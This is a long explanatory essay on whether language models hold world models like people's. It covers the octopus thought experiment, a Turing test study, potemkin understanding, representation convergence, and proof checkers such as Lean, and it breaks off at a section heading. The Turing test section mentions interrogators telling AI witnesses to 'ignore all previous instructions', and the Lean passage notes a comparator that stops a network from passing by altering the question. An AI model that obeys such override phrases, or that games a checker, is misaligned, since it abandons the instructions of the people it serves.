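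This reply explains why conversation usually works between people, but it depends on both sides ranking the candidates similarly. A language model did not evolve alongside its users. Its rankings may still resemble ours, since it learns from text written by people who share them, but a good conversation cannot show that they do. *Concept Alignment* (2024) argues that mutual understanding between people and AI should rest on a shared conceptual structure rather than on performance in language.

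### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller imagined a learner with no access to the world its language describes. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it detects statistical patterns in the messages and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

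The octopus manages small talk well, because A mostly wants company. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A accepts the reply, and in Bender and Koller's words, "A does all the work" of giving it a meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them, but the octopus has nothing useful to send.

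Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M between expressions *e* and the communicative intents *i* that people use them to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering *i* from *e*. An intent concerns something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open. Text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that a system cannot learn M from any amount of text alone.

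Piantadosi and Hill replied in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that meaning comes largely from a concept's role among other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their case with the examples of "justice", "prime number" and "quark", which people also learn without looking at instances. Text records how such concepts relate, so a learner could acquire them from text. The prime number example suggests that the octopus should do better with mathematics than with coconuts, because nobody needs to see or touch a prime number to know which numbers are prime.

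Mandelkern and Linzen offered another reply, which *Agentic Large Language Models* also describes. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because they belong to a community that has long used the name. A model trained on that community's writing might inherit the reference in the same way. But *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that what a word refers to depends on what the speaker intends. Someone who says that a bat is stuck in the window means either the animal or the sporting equipment, and the sounds alone do not determine which. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that whether a text-only model has meaning depends on how meaning is defined. The model lacks meaning if meaning is reference alone, but may have it if meaning includes what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, roughly how an expression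 presents what it refers to.

This dispute matters less for world models than it may seem. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that Bender and Koller's definition would deny meaning even to a system with a rich internal model of the world if it had built that model from text. Under that definition, a network could have a detailed and accurate representation of how catapults work and still, like the octopus in their thought experiment, lack meaning. Other philosophers have used this possibility to argue against Bender and Koller. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses Anders Søgaard's proposal that a model could represent the world because the relations among its internal states match the relations among things. Craik had made a similar point about the tide predictor and the sea.

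Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would eventually give itself away. When they asked GPT-2 for help with the bear, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears. Most of them have also learned from data other than plain text, such as images and people's ratings, and Bender and Koller accept that such data could teach a system some meaning. They also accept that text can contain more than bare form. Public computer code, for instance, includes tests that pair a program's inputs with its correct outputs.

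So the octopus is a poor guide to where present models fail, but still a good account of why failures go unnoticed. The reply "Cool idea, great job!" would have suited a good catapult, a useless one or an unrelated message such as a recipe, so A had no reason to suspect anything.

### What passing a Turing test shows

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that an interrogator should exchange text messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this test with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. In each game, an interrogator held two conversations side by side for up to five minutes, one with another participant and one with an AI system, then judged which of the two was human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games. They gave two of the language models a detailed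 persona in some games and only minimal instructions in others. They also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators were paying attention.

| System | Share of games in which interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, minimal instructions | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 36% |
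| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 21% |

When the models used the persona, both groups of participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person, but only those recruited online did so with Llama. Undergraduates picked Llama 45 per cent of the time, which was not significantly below chance.

The persona was a shy 19-year-old who liked video games and used slang. The instructions were to keep replies usually under five words and not to show wide knowledge. They doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the network, so the improvement came from how it talked. The score above 50 per cent also shows that the test does not simply measure likeness to people, since a perfect copy of the human participants would win half of its games.

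Interrogators rarely asked questions that would reveal a strange world model. In 61 per cent of games they made small talk, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned linguistic style. They did best when they said something odd or used a trick such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. These moves resemble the detours that Vafa and colleagues added to the taxi rides, because both give a model unexpected input.

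Jones and Bergen fairly argue that superficial tricks cannot explain the whole result, because the machine has to seem more human than an actual person in the same game. ELIZA's low score supports this. A model has to follow the thread and answer what it is asked. But a typical game contained only eight messages, so a contradiction had little chance to appear. Jones and Bergen themselves call the test a measure of humanlikeness rather than a direct measure of intelligence. The result is strong evidence that a language model can talk like a person for five minutes, but very weak evidence about how the model represents the world.

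### Why an exam for people may not work for a model

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why asking harder questions, as an examiner would, may not be enough to reveal a world model unlike ours.

Mancoridis and colleagues start with a concept, such as the haiku, and the set X of all texts relevant to it. An interpretation is a function *f* that gives each text in X the value 1 if it counts as a valid use of the concept and 0 otherwise. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. People hold only some of the possible interpretations, which form the set F_h. The corresponding set for language models is F_l.

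A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that any human interpretation *f* in F_h that agrees with *f*\* on every question in S must be *f*\*. A good exam consists of keystone questions. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in S correctly but its interpretation is not *f*\*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades that made a place look more substantial than it was.

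A numerical example shows how much the exam depends on F_h. Suppose a concept has only 20 possible cases, each with a yes-or-no answer, so that there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible interpretations. Five correct answers leave 2¹⁵, or 32,768, and only one of these is right. If all the remaining interpretations were equally likely, the five answers would not help predict the sixth.

Suppose that people hold only four interpretations of "haiku". The correct one, simplified, is a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables. Some people think the pattern is five, eight and five, some accept any three-line poem, and some accept any poem of 17 syllables. Two questions are enough to tell whether someone holds the correct interpretation. Rejecting a 5-8-5 poem rules out the first two mistaken views, and also rejecting a two-line poem of 17 syllables rules out the third. For a system that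 might hold any interpretation at all, the same two answers would leave 262,144 possibilities.

Exams can be short because people misunderstand concepts in few and predictable ways. Mancoridis and colleagues prove that keystones are valid for models if F_l = F_h, meaning that models and people can misunderstand a concept in exactly the same ways. This condition is slightly stronger than the argument needs. If a model had a misunderstanding that no person shares, the exam would still work as long as that misunderstanding led to a wrong answer on at least one keystone question. The exam fails when a model can misunderstand the concept in a way that still gives the right answer to every question.

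The figure of a million also exaggerates the danger, because a trained network does not pick an interpretation at random. When several patterns fit the data, every learning system tends to favor certain kinds, a tendency known as its inductive bias. If a network's bias happens to be close to ours, an exam for people will work reasonably well on it. Quine's linguist likewise relies on the speakers happening to have a bias close to the linguist's own.

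Benchmark scores are still informative. A model that answers 95 per cent of one sample of exam questions correctly should do about as well on another sample from the same exam. But it is doubtful that a high score shows everything about a model that it is supposed to show about a person, such as being able to use the concept in a new setting.

### Good definitions and poor use

Mancoridis and colleagues then tested whether models that could define a concept could also use it. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts: 12 from literature, 9 from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. The definition served as the keystone, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time.

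When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples as fitting the concept or not, to generate an example that met extra conditions, and to edit an example so that it did or did not fit. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word did not rhyme.

The overall potemkin rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate to make 1 mean guessing. About 27.5 per cent of the classification answers were therefore wrong. The other two rates are ordinary error rates, so models failed at generation and editing more often than at classification.

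The results by subject are more revealing. The table undoes the doubling and averages the seven models' error rates after a correct definition.

| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Game theory has strict rules. For example, a strategy is strictly dominant if it gives its player a higher payoff than every alternative, whatever the other players do, and a program can check this from a table of payoffs. The models had their highest error rates in game theory, where programs marked everything the models generated or edited. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task there, despite having defined the concepts correctly. Psychologists marked the examples of biases and accepted most of them, but it is often arguable which bias a story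 shows.

This pattern would be expected if strict rules expose faults that fluent language hides, but it does not prove that they do, because the game theory tasks may simply have been harder. Some required a table of payoffs in which a player's best plan was to choose one action with a particular probability, which takes calculation as well as a grasp of the concept. Each model also generated only one example per concept, so the rates for a single model are rough. Classification shows the opposite pattern, with the most errors on psychological biases. The right answer in those tasks was the majority view of three psychologists on Reddit posts, so some of the models' errors may reflect cases on which reasonable people differ.

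Mancoridis and colleagues also tried to distinguish a model with an odd but stable concept from one that contradicts itself. They asked nine models for valid and invalid examples of each concept, then showed each model its own examples in a separate query and asked whether they were valid. This test needs no human marker because it only compares a model's answers with each other. The overall incoherence score was 0.22. The score is again doubled, so about 11 per cent of the judgements did not match the model's earlier answers. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini, which works through a problem before answering, scored 0.03.

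Many of these models therefore treated the same example differently when they wrote it and when they judged it. In those cases, this is evidence against a coherent but alien concept. But some mismatches may be slips. A person who writes a bad rhyme in a hurry and spots it a minute later has one concept of rhyme and used it carelessly. Beckmann and colleagues found something similar in the taxi network, which had a good map but sometimes lost track of its position. The incoherence score cannot distinguish careless use of one concept from two conflicting concepts.

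In another test, each model first answered a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. If its answer was right, it wrote and answered related questions, then graded answers to them, including some in which it had deliberately put an error. About 31 per cent of the grades differed from the expected ones, a rate the paper doubles and reports as 0.62. In one case Claude correctly answered that two people whose parents' grandfathers were brothers were third cousins, but did not mark that answer correct when grading it. Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model may also approve its own wrong answers. That is too confident, because a model can make an arithmetic mistake or miss a small change while grading without misunderstanding the concept. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which had very low incoherence scores, did not do especially well on this test.

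### What the critics say

The most serious criticism is that Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tasks. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, notes that students often pass exams by memorising definitions they cannot apply. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren’t people* similarly notes that exams do not always reflect students' abilities. If many people can define a mixed-strategy equilibrium but cannot construct one, then a definition is not a keystone, and a model that fails in the same way is not showing a strange kind of understanding.

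Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether their tasks were too hard for people, but answered with selected examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make. The rhyme example is convincing, the payoff tables less so. They also tried a stricter keystone, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications, and found that it predicted later success only modestly better. The stricter keystone helps with the worry that one definition is too little evidence, but it doesn't show how people would do on the tasks.

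The post's writer also questions the use of Reddit posts and of experts hired through a freelancing site, and objects that doubling inflates the failure rates. The first objection does not apply to game theory, where economics doctoral students wrote the classification examples and programs graded the other tasks. The second is reasonable for classification, but the writer also halves the rates for generation and editing, which were never doubled. That mistake makes the models look better than they were, yet the writer still doubts that people would fail as often.

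Studies that do include people have mixed results. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) compared 115 people with four models, including GPT-4o, on rules such as "no vehicles in the park". The researchers varied whether someone in the story broke the wording of the rule and whether they defeated its purpose, and wrote new stories to guard against memorised answers. They took the results as evidence that the models had mastered the concept. *CogGym* (2026) compared models with people across 258 experiments from cognitive science. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers matched people's almost perfectly in some experiments and hardly at all in others, sometimes within the same original paper. Passing one test designed for people therefore does not reliably predict whether a model will answer like a person on the next.

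The models in the potemkin study are also old, and only one of the seven in the main test, DeepSeek-R1, was built to reason at length. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) applied the idea to five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used ARC, a set of puzzles about coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The researchers added five tasks based on the same rule: write a program for it, tell valid pairs from invalid ones, create a new pair, repair a damaged pair, and work backwards from a finished grid. Programs checked all the answers.

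On 400 well-known puzzles, the models produced the right grid 63 to 89 per cent of the time but passed all five extra tasks on only 21 to 58 per cent. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1 to 8 per cent. Some of the drop comes from requiring all five passes, since a model with an independent 85 per cent chance of passing each task would pass all five only 44 per cent of the time. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score on the ordinary puzzles but passed all five extra tasks almost twice as often as MiniMax M2.5, a difference that could not be seen from the ordinary score alone.

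Beger and colleagues also looked at cases in which a model wrote a correct program but made a mistake on another task. The mistaken answer agreed with the model's program only 21 per cent of the time. A low figure was almost guaranteed, because a wrong answer has to disagree with a correct program, but it does rule out the explanation that the models were mostly applying a slightly different rule faithfully.

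Most of the inconsistency may come from variation between attempts. The models had to work out the rule afresh for each task, mostly with little time to reason. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the next, but only 146 of these puzzles were the same. On 20 puzzles it had already passed, it failed at least once in 25.5 per cent of trials when given five different tasks, and in 20.2 per cent when given a single kind of task five times. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers left out the task of creating a new pair.

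The new puzzles had passed only an informal check, which required at least one of two or three team members to find the right grid. Beger and colleagues did not measure how often people pass all five tasks, so their results are better evidence that models use a rule inconsistently than that people would not do the same.

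## The view that language forces models towards the human picture

Training tests far more consequences of what a chatbot has learned than a conversation does. The chatbot learned from text written by millions of people who share one world. If its picture of that world were very different from theirs, it would keep predicting the wrong words, and training would keep correcting it. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell quotes Sutskever's view that the network ends up with "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world, including people's hopes and motivations.

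In the earlier example of a system that gets five of a belief's 100 consequences wrong, a short conversation will probably miss every error, but a test of 90 consequences chosen at random would miss them all only about once in 300,000 tries. Training text probably covers most consequences of common beliefs, so training is likely to correct an error that a chat would miss. This argument is weaker than it looks, because people don't choose what to write about at random. Hardly anyone records that a cup stayed where they left it, and nobody writes about distinctions that people don't draw, so errors about such things add almost nothing to a network's training loss.

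The argument also treats the world and the human picture of it as the same thing. Some writers know that a heavy ball and a light one fall equally fast in a vacuum, and others think the heavy one falls faster. To predict both kinds of writer well, a network has to represent the physics, the common mistake and the signs of which kind is writing. Training for accurate prediction therefore rewards a network for representing what people think, which is only sometimes true, and does not obviously reward it for holding a single picture of the world.

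### Why different networks might end up alike

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known version of the argument. It proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. On this view, photographs and sentences are like those shadows because both are partial records of the same world.

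"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work well for a thousand tasks than for ten, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Larger networks can represent more functions and are more likely to find the best one. Networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, which narrows the options further. These reasons make convergence plausible, but many representations may still remain, and those that are simple for a network need not be natural for a person.

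Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for an idealised world. In this world, each kind of data records every event in its own code and loses nothing. A network sees pairs of observations, *a* and *b*, and learns to judge whether they occurred close together. At its best, it gives each observation a list of numbers *f* such that:

*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = PMI(*a*, *b*) + constant, where PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))]

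Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If 1 per cent of passages mention red, 0.1 per cent mention strawberries and 0.05 per cent mention both, the two occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, and their PMI is log 50, or about 3.9. Recording the same events in pixels instead of words would not change how often they occur together, so a network trained on images would learn the same similarities as one trained on text.

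Real data lose information. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and Huh and colleagues give "I believe in the freedom of speech" as a sentence that no image conveys. Another limitation of the proof matters more for world models: PMI is the same in both directions, so it does not record which of two events came first or the rule by which one leads to the other.

### Colour, places and dates

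Colour is a good test because a network trained only on text has no visual input. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that the distances between colours inside language models closely matched the distances people perceive, and that the match was closer in larger models. Huh and colleagues reproduced the result and found roughly the same layout of colours when they derived it from how often colours occur together in photographs.

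Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark did something similar for geography and history in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They trained linear probes on the activity of Llama 2 models as the models read the names of places and events. The probes could estimate where a place was and when an event happened.

These are impressive results for networks that learned from text, but they concern fixed facts. Mitchell places such findings at the level of maps on Andreas's scale of world models, well below simulators. Mitchell adds that simply counting which words occur together produces some of the same spatial patterns. Mitchell also knows of little evidence that language models contain detailed causal simulations.

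### Ordinary, unlikely, impossible and nonsensical events

A sense of what can and cannot happen is closer to a set of rules. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for this sense inside 11 language models with up to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

The researchers used sentences that differ only in how plausible they are. For example, someone might chill a drink with ice (ordinary), snow (unlikely), fire (impossible) or yesterday (nonsensical). People easily tell impossible events from nonsensical ones, although *Shades of Zero* (2025), which supplied most of the sentences, found that they rate both as having almost no chance of happening. A single scale of likelihood would therefore miss this distinction.

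For each pair of categories, Lepori and colleagues recorded a network's internal activity at the full stop of each sentence. They subtracted the activity for one sentence from the activity for its partner, then averaged these differences over many sentence pairs. This average gives a direction in the network's activity that runs from, say, impossible to ordinary. To classify a new pair of sentences, they checked which one lay further along that direction.

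These directions also worked on sentences from other studies, including some that described a different kind of impossibility. The original impossible sentences described violations of the laws of physics, while one of the new ones described someone about to be born with two wings. The directions also worked on sentences designed to mislead. A network may assign a higher probability to "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" than to the same sentence ending in "traveler", because microscopes are closely associated with research. In such pairs, the wrong sentence systematically had the higher probability, but the internal directions usually identified the right one. Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* reports roughly 85 per cent accuracy even in distinguishing unlikely events from impossible ones, where guessing would score 50.

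The method worked much worse in models with fewer than two billion parameters. As models got larger or trained for longer, nonsense separated from the other categories first, and unlikely events separated from impossible ones last. Young children also find that last distinction hard.

Lepori and colleagues then tested whether the directions could predict how people disagree. They measured each sentence's position along three of the directions and trained a simple statistical model to predict from these positions the share of people who would choose each category. They always tested it on a sentence left out of its training. The table shows some of their examples for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model.

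| Someone is about to … | Predicted from internal directions | Predicted from sentence probability | People who said it was possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 99% | 70% | 100% |
| clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

Brown's article quotes Lepori as saying that where people split evenly between two categories, "the models were assigning roughly 50% probability as well". This slightly overstates the result, because the probabilities came from the statistical model, which had learned from people's answers to the other sentences. It is remarkable that the network's activity contains enough information to predict human disagreement, but nobody showed that the network itself was uncertain in the same cases.

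It is also unclear how much the networks rely on these directions. When the researchers pushed Gemma 2 2B towards the impossible, it completed "Someone fed the child with a" with "new song" and "video game". But it completed "Someone fixed the car with a" with "laser" and "3D printer", which are odd but possible. The researchers describe this evidence as preliminary.

This is the best evidence here for the view that language pushes models towards the human picture. The networks learned a distinction that people make, and cases that were borderline for people tended to be borderline for the networks too. But four broad categories are a coarse test of a world model. A network could classify "chilling a drink using fire" correctly and still be wrong about how fast ice melts. Lepori and colleagues suggest testing whether models represent many different violations of physics as impossible, which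 would be a harder test.

### How much do networks agree with each other?

If many networks trained in different ways arrive at one picture, that picture is less likely to be an accident of any one design. Huh and colleagues measured agreement with 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision network. For its caption, they found the ten most similar captions according to a language model. The alignment score is the average share of these neighbours that match:

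score = (1/*n*) Σ |N_A(*i*) ∩ N_B(*i*)| / *k*

Here *n* is 1,024, *k* is 10, and N_A(*i*) and N_B(*i*) are the two sets of neighbours of item *i*. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Better language models agreed more with vision networks, but the highest scores were only about 0.16, so fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or real disagreement.

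They had also reported a weaker trend in a global measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA rises with network size even when two networks have nothing in common. Wider networks get higher scores by chance. Deeper networks do too, because researchers usually report the best match among all the layers, and deeper networks have more layers to compare.

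Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling the data so that captions no longer belonged to their images, and recalculating the best match each time. This showed what score chance alone could produce, and they counted only agreement above it. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and the shared-neighbours score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks increasingly agree on which things are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are. They called this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student, and presented it as a refinement of the original hypothesis.

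This correction may remove too much. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the correction turned a rising trend in CKA (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85) in the LLaMA 1 family, because the chance score for the best pair of layers grew faster with model size than the real score. When they compared layers fixed in advance, the correction did not change the trend's direction. It is therefore still unclear whether networks converge globally.

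In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argued that convergence extends beyond close neighbours. They joined each network's items into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects them all, and found that better models shared more of these links. But every such tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 per cent of the shared ones, so most of the apparently global agreement was local.

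The local agreement is also coarse. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million images and captions. In a set that large, the nearest neighbour in a vision network may be a car in the same pose, while the nearest neighbour in a language model may be a caption about the same make of car. The share of neighbours that matched between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For two vision networks, or two language models, the share was still between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets.

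When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1 per cent of the collection, agreement between images and text stayed stable as the collection grew. Both kinds of network sort items into similar broad categories but arrange them differently within each category. Longer captions helped only up to about 250 words. The trend has levelled off for recent language models when researchers rank them by reasoning ability.

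*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models on 800 problems. In mathematics, the models' internal activity was more alike on problems that most of them solved than on problems that most of them failed, with a CKA of 0.89 against 0.76. The reverse was true in science, common sense and questions about popular misconceptions, though for common sense the difference was tiny. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so successful models have to work in similar ways. This would fit the idea that strict subjects force models towards one picture more strongly than ordinary language does. But the result is a hint at most, because they used CKA without the correction for chance, and untrained networks scored higher than trained ones in their own data.

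### Agreement with people

Convergence between networks would not make them human-like. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) points out that two networks could converge on a distinction for which people have no concept. Probes are unlikely to find such distinctions, because researchers usually build probes from categories that people already use.

Agreement can also have causes other than a shared reality. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and vision networks learn mostly from photographs of what people chose to photograph. Huh and colleagues add that many researchers try to imitate human reasoning, which could push their systems towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, argues that some of the measured alignment may be spurious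 correlation. The comparison with shuffled data makes spurious correlation a less likely explanation for shared neighbours, but it cannot show what those neighbours represent.

Direct comparisons also show that language models agree with people more on broad categories than on finer distinctions. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) found that the models group things into much the same broad categories as people do. But people also see some members of a category as more typical than others, so a robin seems more of a bird than a penguin. Correlations between the models' internal similarities and people's typicality ratings were about 0.25 to 0.40 for models built mainly to represent text, and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. Larger models did not do consistently better.

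*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), a study of Italian words, asked models to pick the more typical of two members of a category. The models did worse in categories for which people could name many members. According to earlier work reviewed in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, language models may also struggle to judge how strongly a word relates to touch, smell or movement, although further training on some human ratings improved their judgements considerably.

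These differences would rarely show in conversation. Someone can talk sensibly about birds for an hour without revealing whether they think of penguins as unusual birds. So language probably pushes models towards the human picture, most strongly on the distinctions that people write about all the time, but it has not produced the same picture in detail. Agreement on the broad categories is poor evidence of agreement on the details.

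### People are inconsistent too

Comparing models with "the human picture" assumes that people have one. Lepori and colleagues note that people's intuitive theories of physics work well in everyday life but lead to various wrong inferences, as physics teachers have known for decades.

In 1992, David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test of mechanics that needs no calculation. One question is about a head-on collision between a large truck and a small car. By Newton's third law, each exerts the same force on the other, but many students answer that the truck exerts more. The Harvard physicist Eric Mazur found that students who could solve standard textbook problems often got such questions wrong. One of them asked him whether to answer according to the lectures or the way they usually thought about these things.

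That student seems to have had two pictures of mechanics, one for problem sets and one for everything else. Researchers disagree about the everyday picture. Michael McCloskey argued that it is a fairly coherent but mistaken theory, in which a moving object carries a force that gradually runs out. Andrea diSessa argued that it consists of many small intuitions, and that different situations bring different ones to mind. The dispute closely resembles the one over whether Othello networks have a world model or a bag of heuristics.

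People also overestimate how much they understand. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write a step-by-step explanation of how each one works. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the devices. The drop was much smaller for facts such as the capitals of countries, perhaps because people can easily tell whether they remember a name. They can go on feeling that they understand a zip until someone asks for the details, which rarely happens in conversation.

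Loose conversation therefore hides inconsistency in any speaker, and a language model is not strange merely because it contradicts itself. The physics students also complicate the claim that strict subjects expose inconsistency. Their homework was fully checkable, yet they passed, because marking covers only the questions set and a student could answer the standard problems with a memorised method.

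We know students' errors better than we know language models' errors. The belief that the truck pushes harder is so common that the test offers it as an answer, and a teacher who hears it from a student can guess what else that student will get wrong. A few dozen questions are enough because teachers have seen the same mistakes many times. Keystone questions depend on this familiarity. Some of a language model's errors may be just as familiar, since it learned partly from people's mistakes. Others are unfamiliar, such as explaining a rhyme scheme correctly and then choosing a word that doesn't rhyme. Nobody has a comparable list of errors for language models, and a list made for one model might not fit the next.

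## The view that a checker can replace a consistent world model

A proof checker rejects a false step whether or not anyone has seen that kind of mistake before, so a mathematician who has one doesn't need a list of a language model's usual errors. If strict rules expose errors, they also let people discard them, so a model with a badly inconsistent picture of mathematics could still produce correct proofs. Contrary to the argument about strict rules, consistency would then matter least in the subjects where inconsistency is easiest to detect.

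### Generating and checking

In this method, a person sets a goal, a network writes an attempt, and a checker tests it. If the attempt fails, the network tries again, often with the checker's error message added to its input. The slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* give a small example in Lean. The goal is a file with two gaps, one for a number and one for a proof that the number is greater than 37. If the network proposes 12, Lean will reject any proof it offers. If it proposes 38, a one-word instruction makes Lean do the comparison and accept the result. Another program, the comparator, then checks the solution against the original file so that the network cannot pass by changing the question, and neither check depends on how the network arrived at 38.

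Suppose a network has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent try. The chance that at least one of 500 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent. But someone who had to trust the network's first answer would get a wrong one 99 per cent of the time.

The tries have to be independent, though. An average of one success in 100 could also mean that the network always solves one problem in 100 and never solves the other 99, in which case more tries wouldn't help. With a checker, a network that is consistently wrong can therefore do worse than an inconsistent one. For example, the network that represents the walker's line with six positions will always answer that the walker can move right five times from position 1, and the checker will reject that answer every time. A network that sometimes confuses positions may occasionally give the correct answer, four.

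The number of attempts needed also depends on what the checker tests. If the network has an even chance of getting each step of a 20-step argument right, and the checker tests only the finished argument, the network needs 2²⁰ attempts on average, or about a million. If the checker tests every step and the network repeats only the steps that fail, it needs an average of two attempts per step, or 40 in all.

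| Chance of getting each step right | Average full attempts, checking only the end | Average step attempts, checking every step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,048,576 | 40 |
| 70% | 1,253 | 29 |
| 90% | 8.2 | 22 |
| 99% | 1.2 | 20 |

A poor network needs only about twice as much work as an excellent one if the checker tests every step, but the difference is enormous if the checker tests only the end.

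The right-hand column makes the view look stronger than it is, because it assumes that every step that passes also brings the argument closer to its goal. Lean tests only whether a step is valid. A network could write a thousand valid lines about even numbers without getting any nearer to a theorem about primes. In practice, a network usually splits a theorem into smaller statements, called lemmas, shows that the theorem follows from them, and then tries to prove each lemma. Lean can accept the proof that the theorem follows from the lemmas even if one of them is false. It will reject every attempted proof of the false lemma, but it also rejects failed proofs of true lemmas that are merely difficult, so rejections alone don't show whether a lemma is false. Choosing lemmas well takes some sense of what is true before it is proved, so a consistent world model could still save a great deal of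 work.

### A consistent picture outside the network

Having a network generate proofs and a checker test them works partly because the checking software supplies some of the consistency that the network would otherwise need from an internal world model. Lean treats a statement the same way however a proof arrives at it, and its main library, Mathlib, fixes what the terms mean. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions. A network may get a definition wrong from one page to the next, but a proof built on Mathlib has to use the library's version.

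A checker only helps if it is free of contradictions, since a contradictory system would accept a proof of anything. Bertrand Russell found such a contradiction in 1901 in the set of all sets that do not contain themselves, which would contain itself exactly when it doesn't. Lean avoids the problem by using type theory, in which, as Hales explains, writing down such a set is a syntax error. Hales also cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that translates a version of this type theory into ordinary set theory with extra assumptions about very large sets. A contradiction in the type theory would therefore produce one in the set theory, which mathematicians have studied for much longer.

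The program that applies the rules can still have bugs. Xena links to an August 2026 account of a bug in Lean's kernel, of a kind that can let a false proof through. A second, independently written kernel gives some protection, because a false proof would have to get past both.

### Training on checked answers

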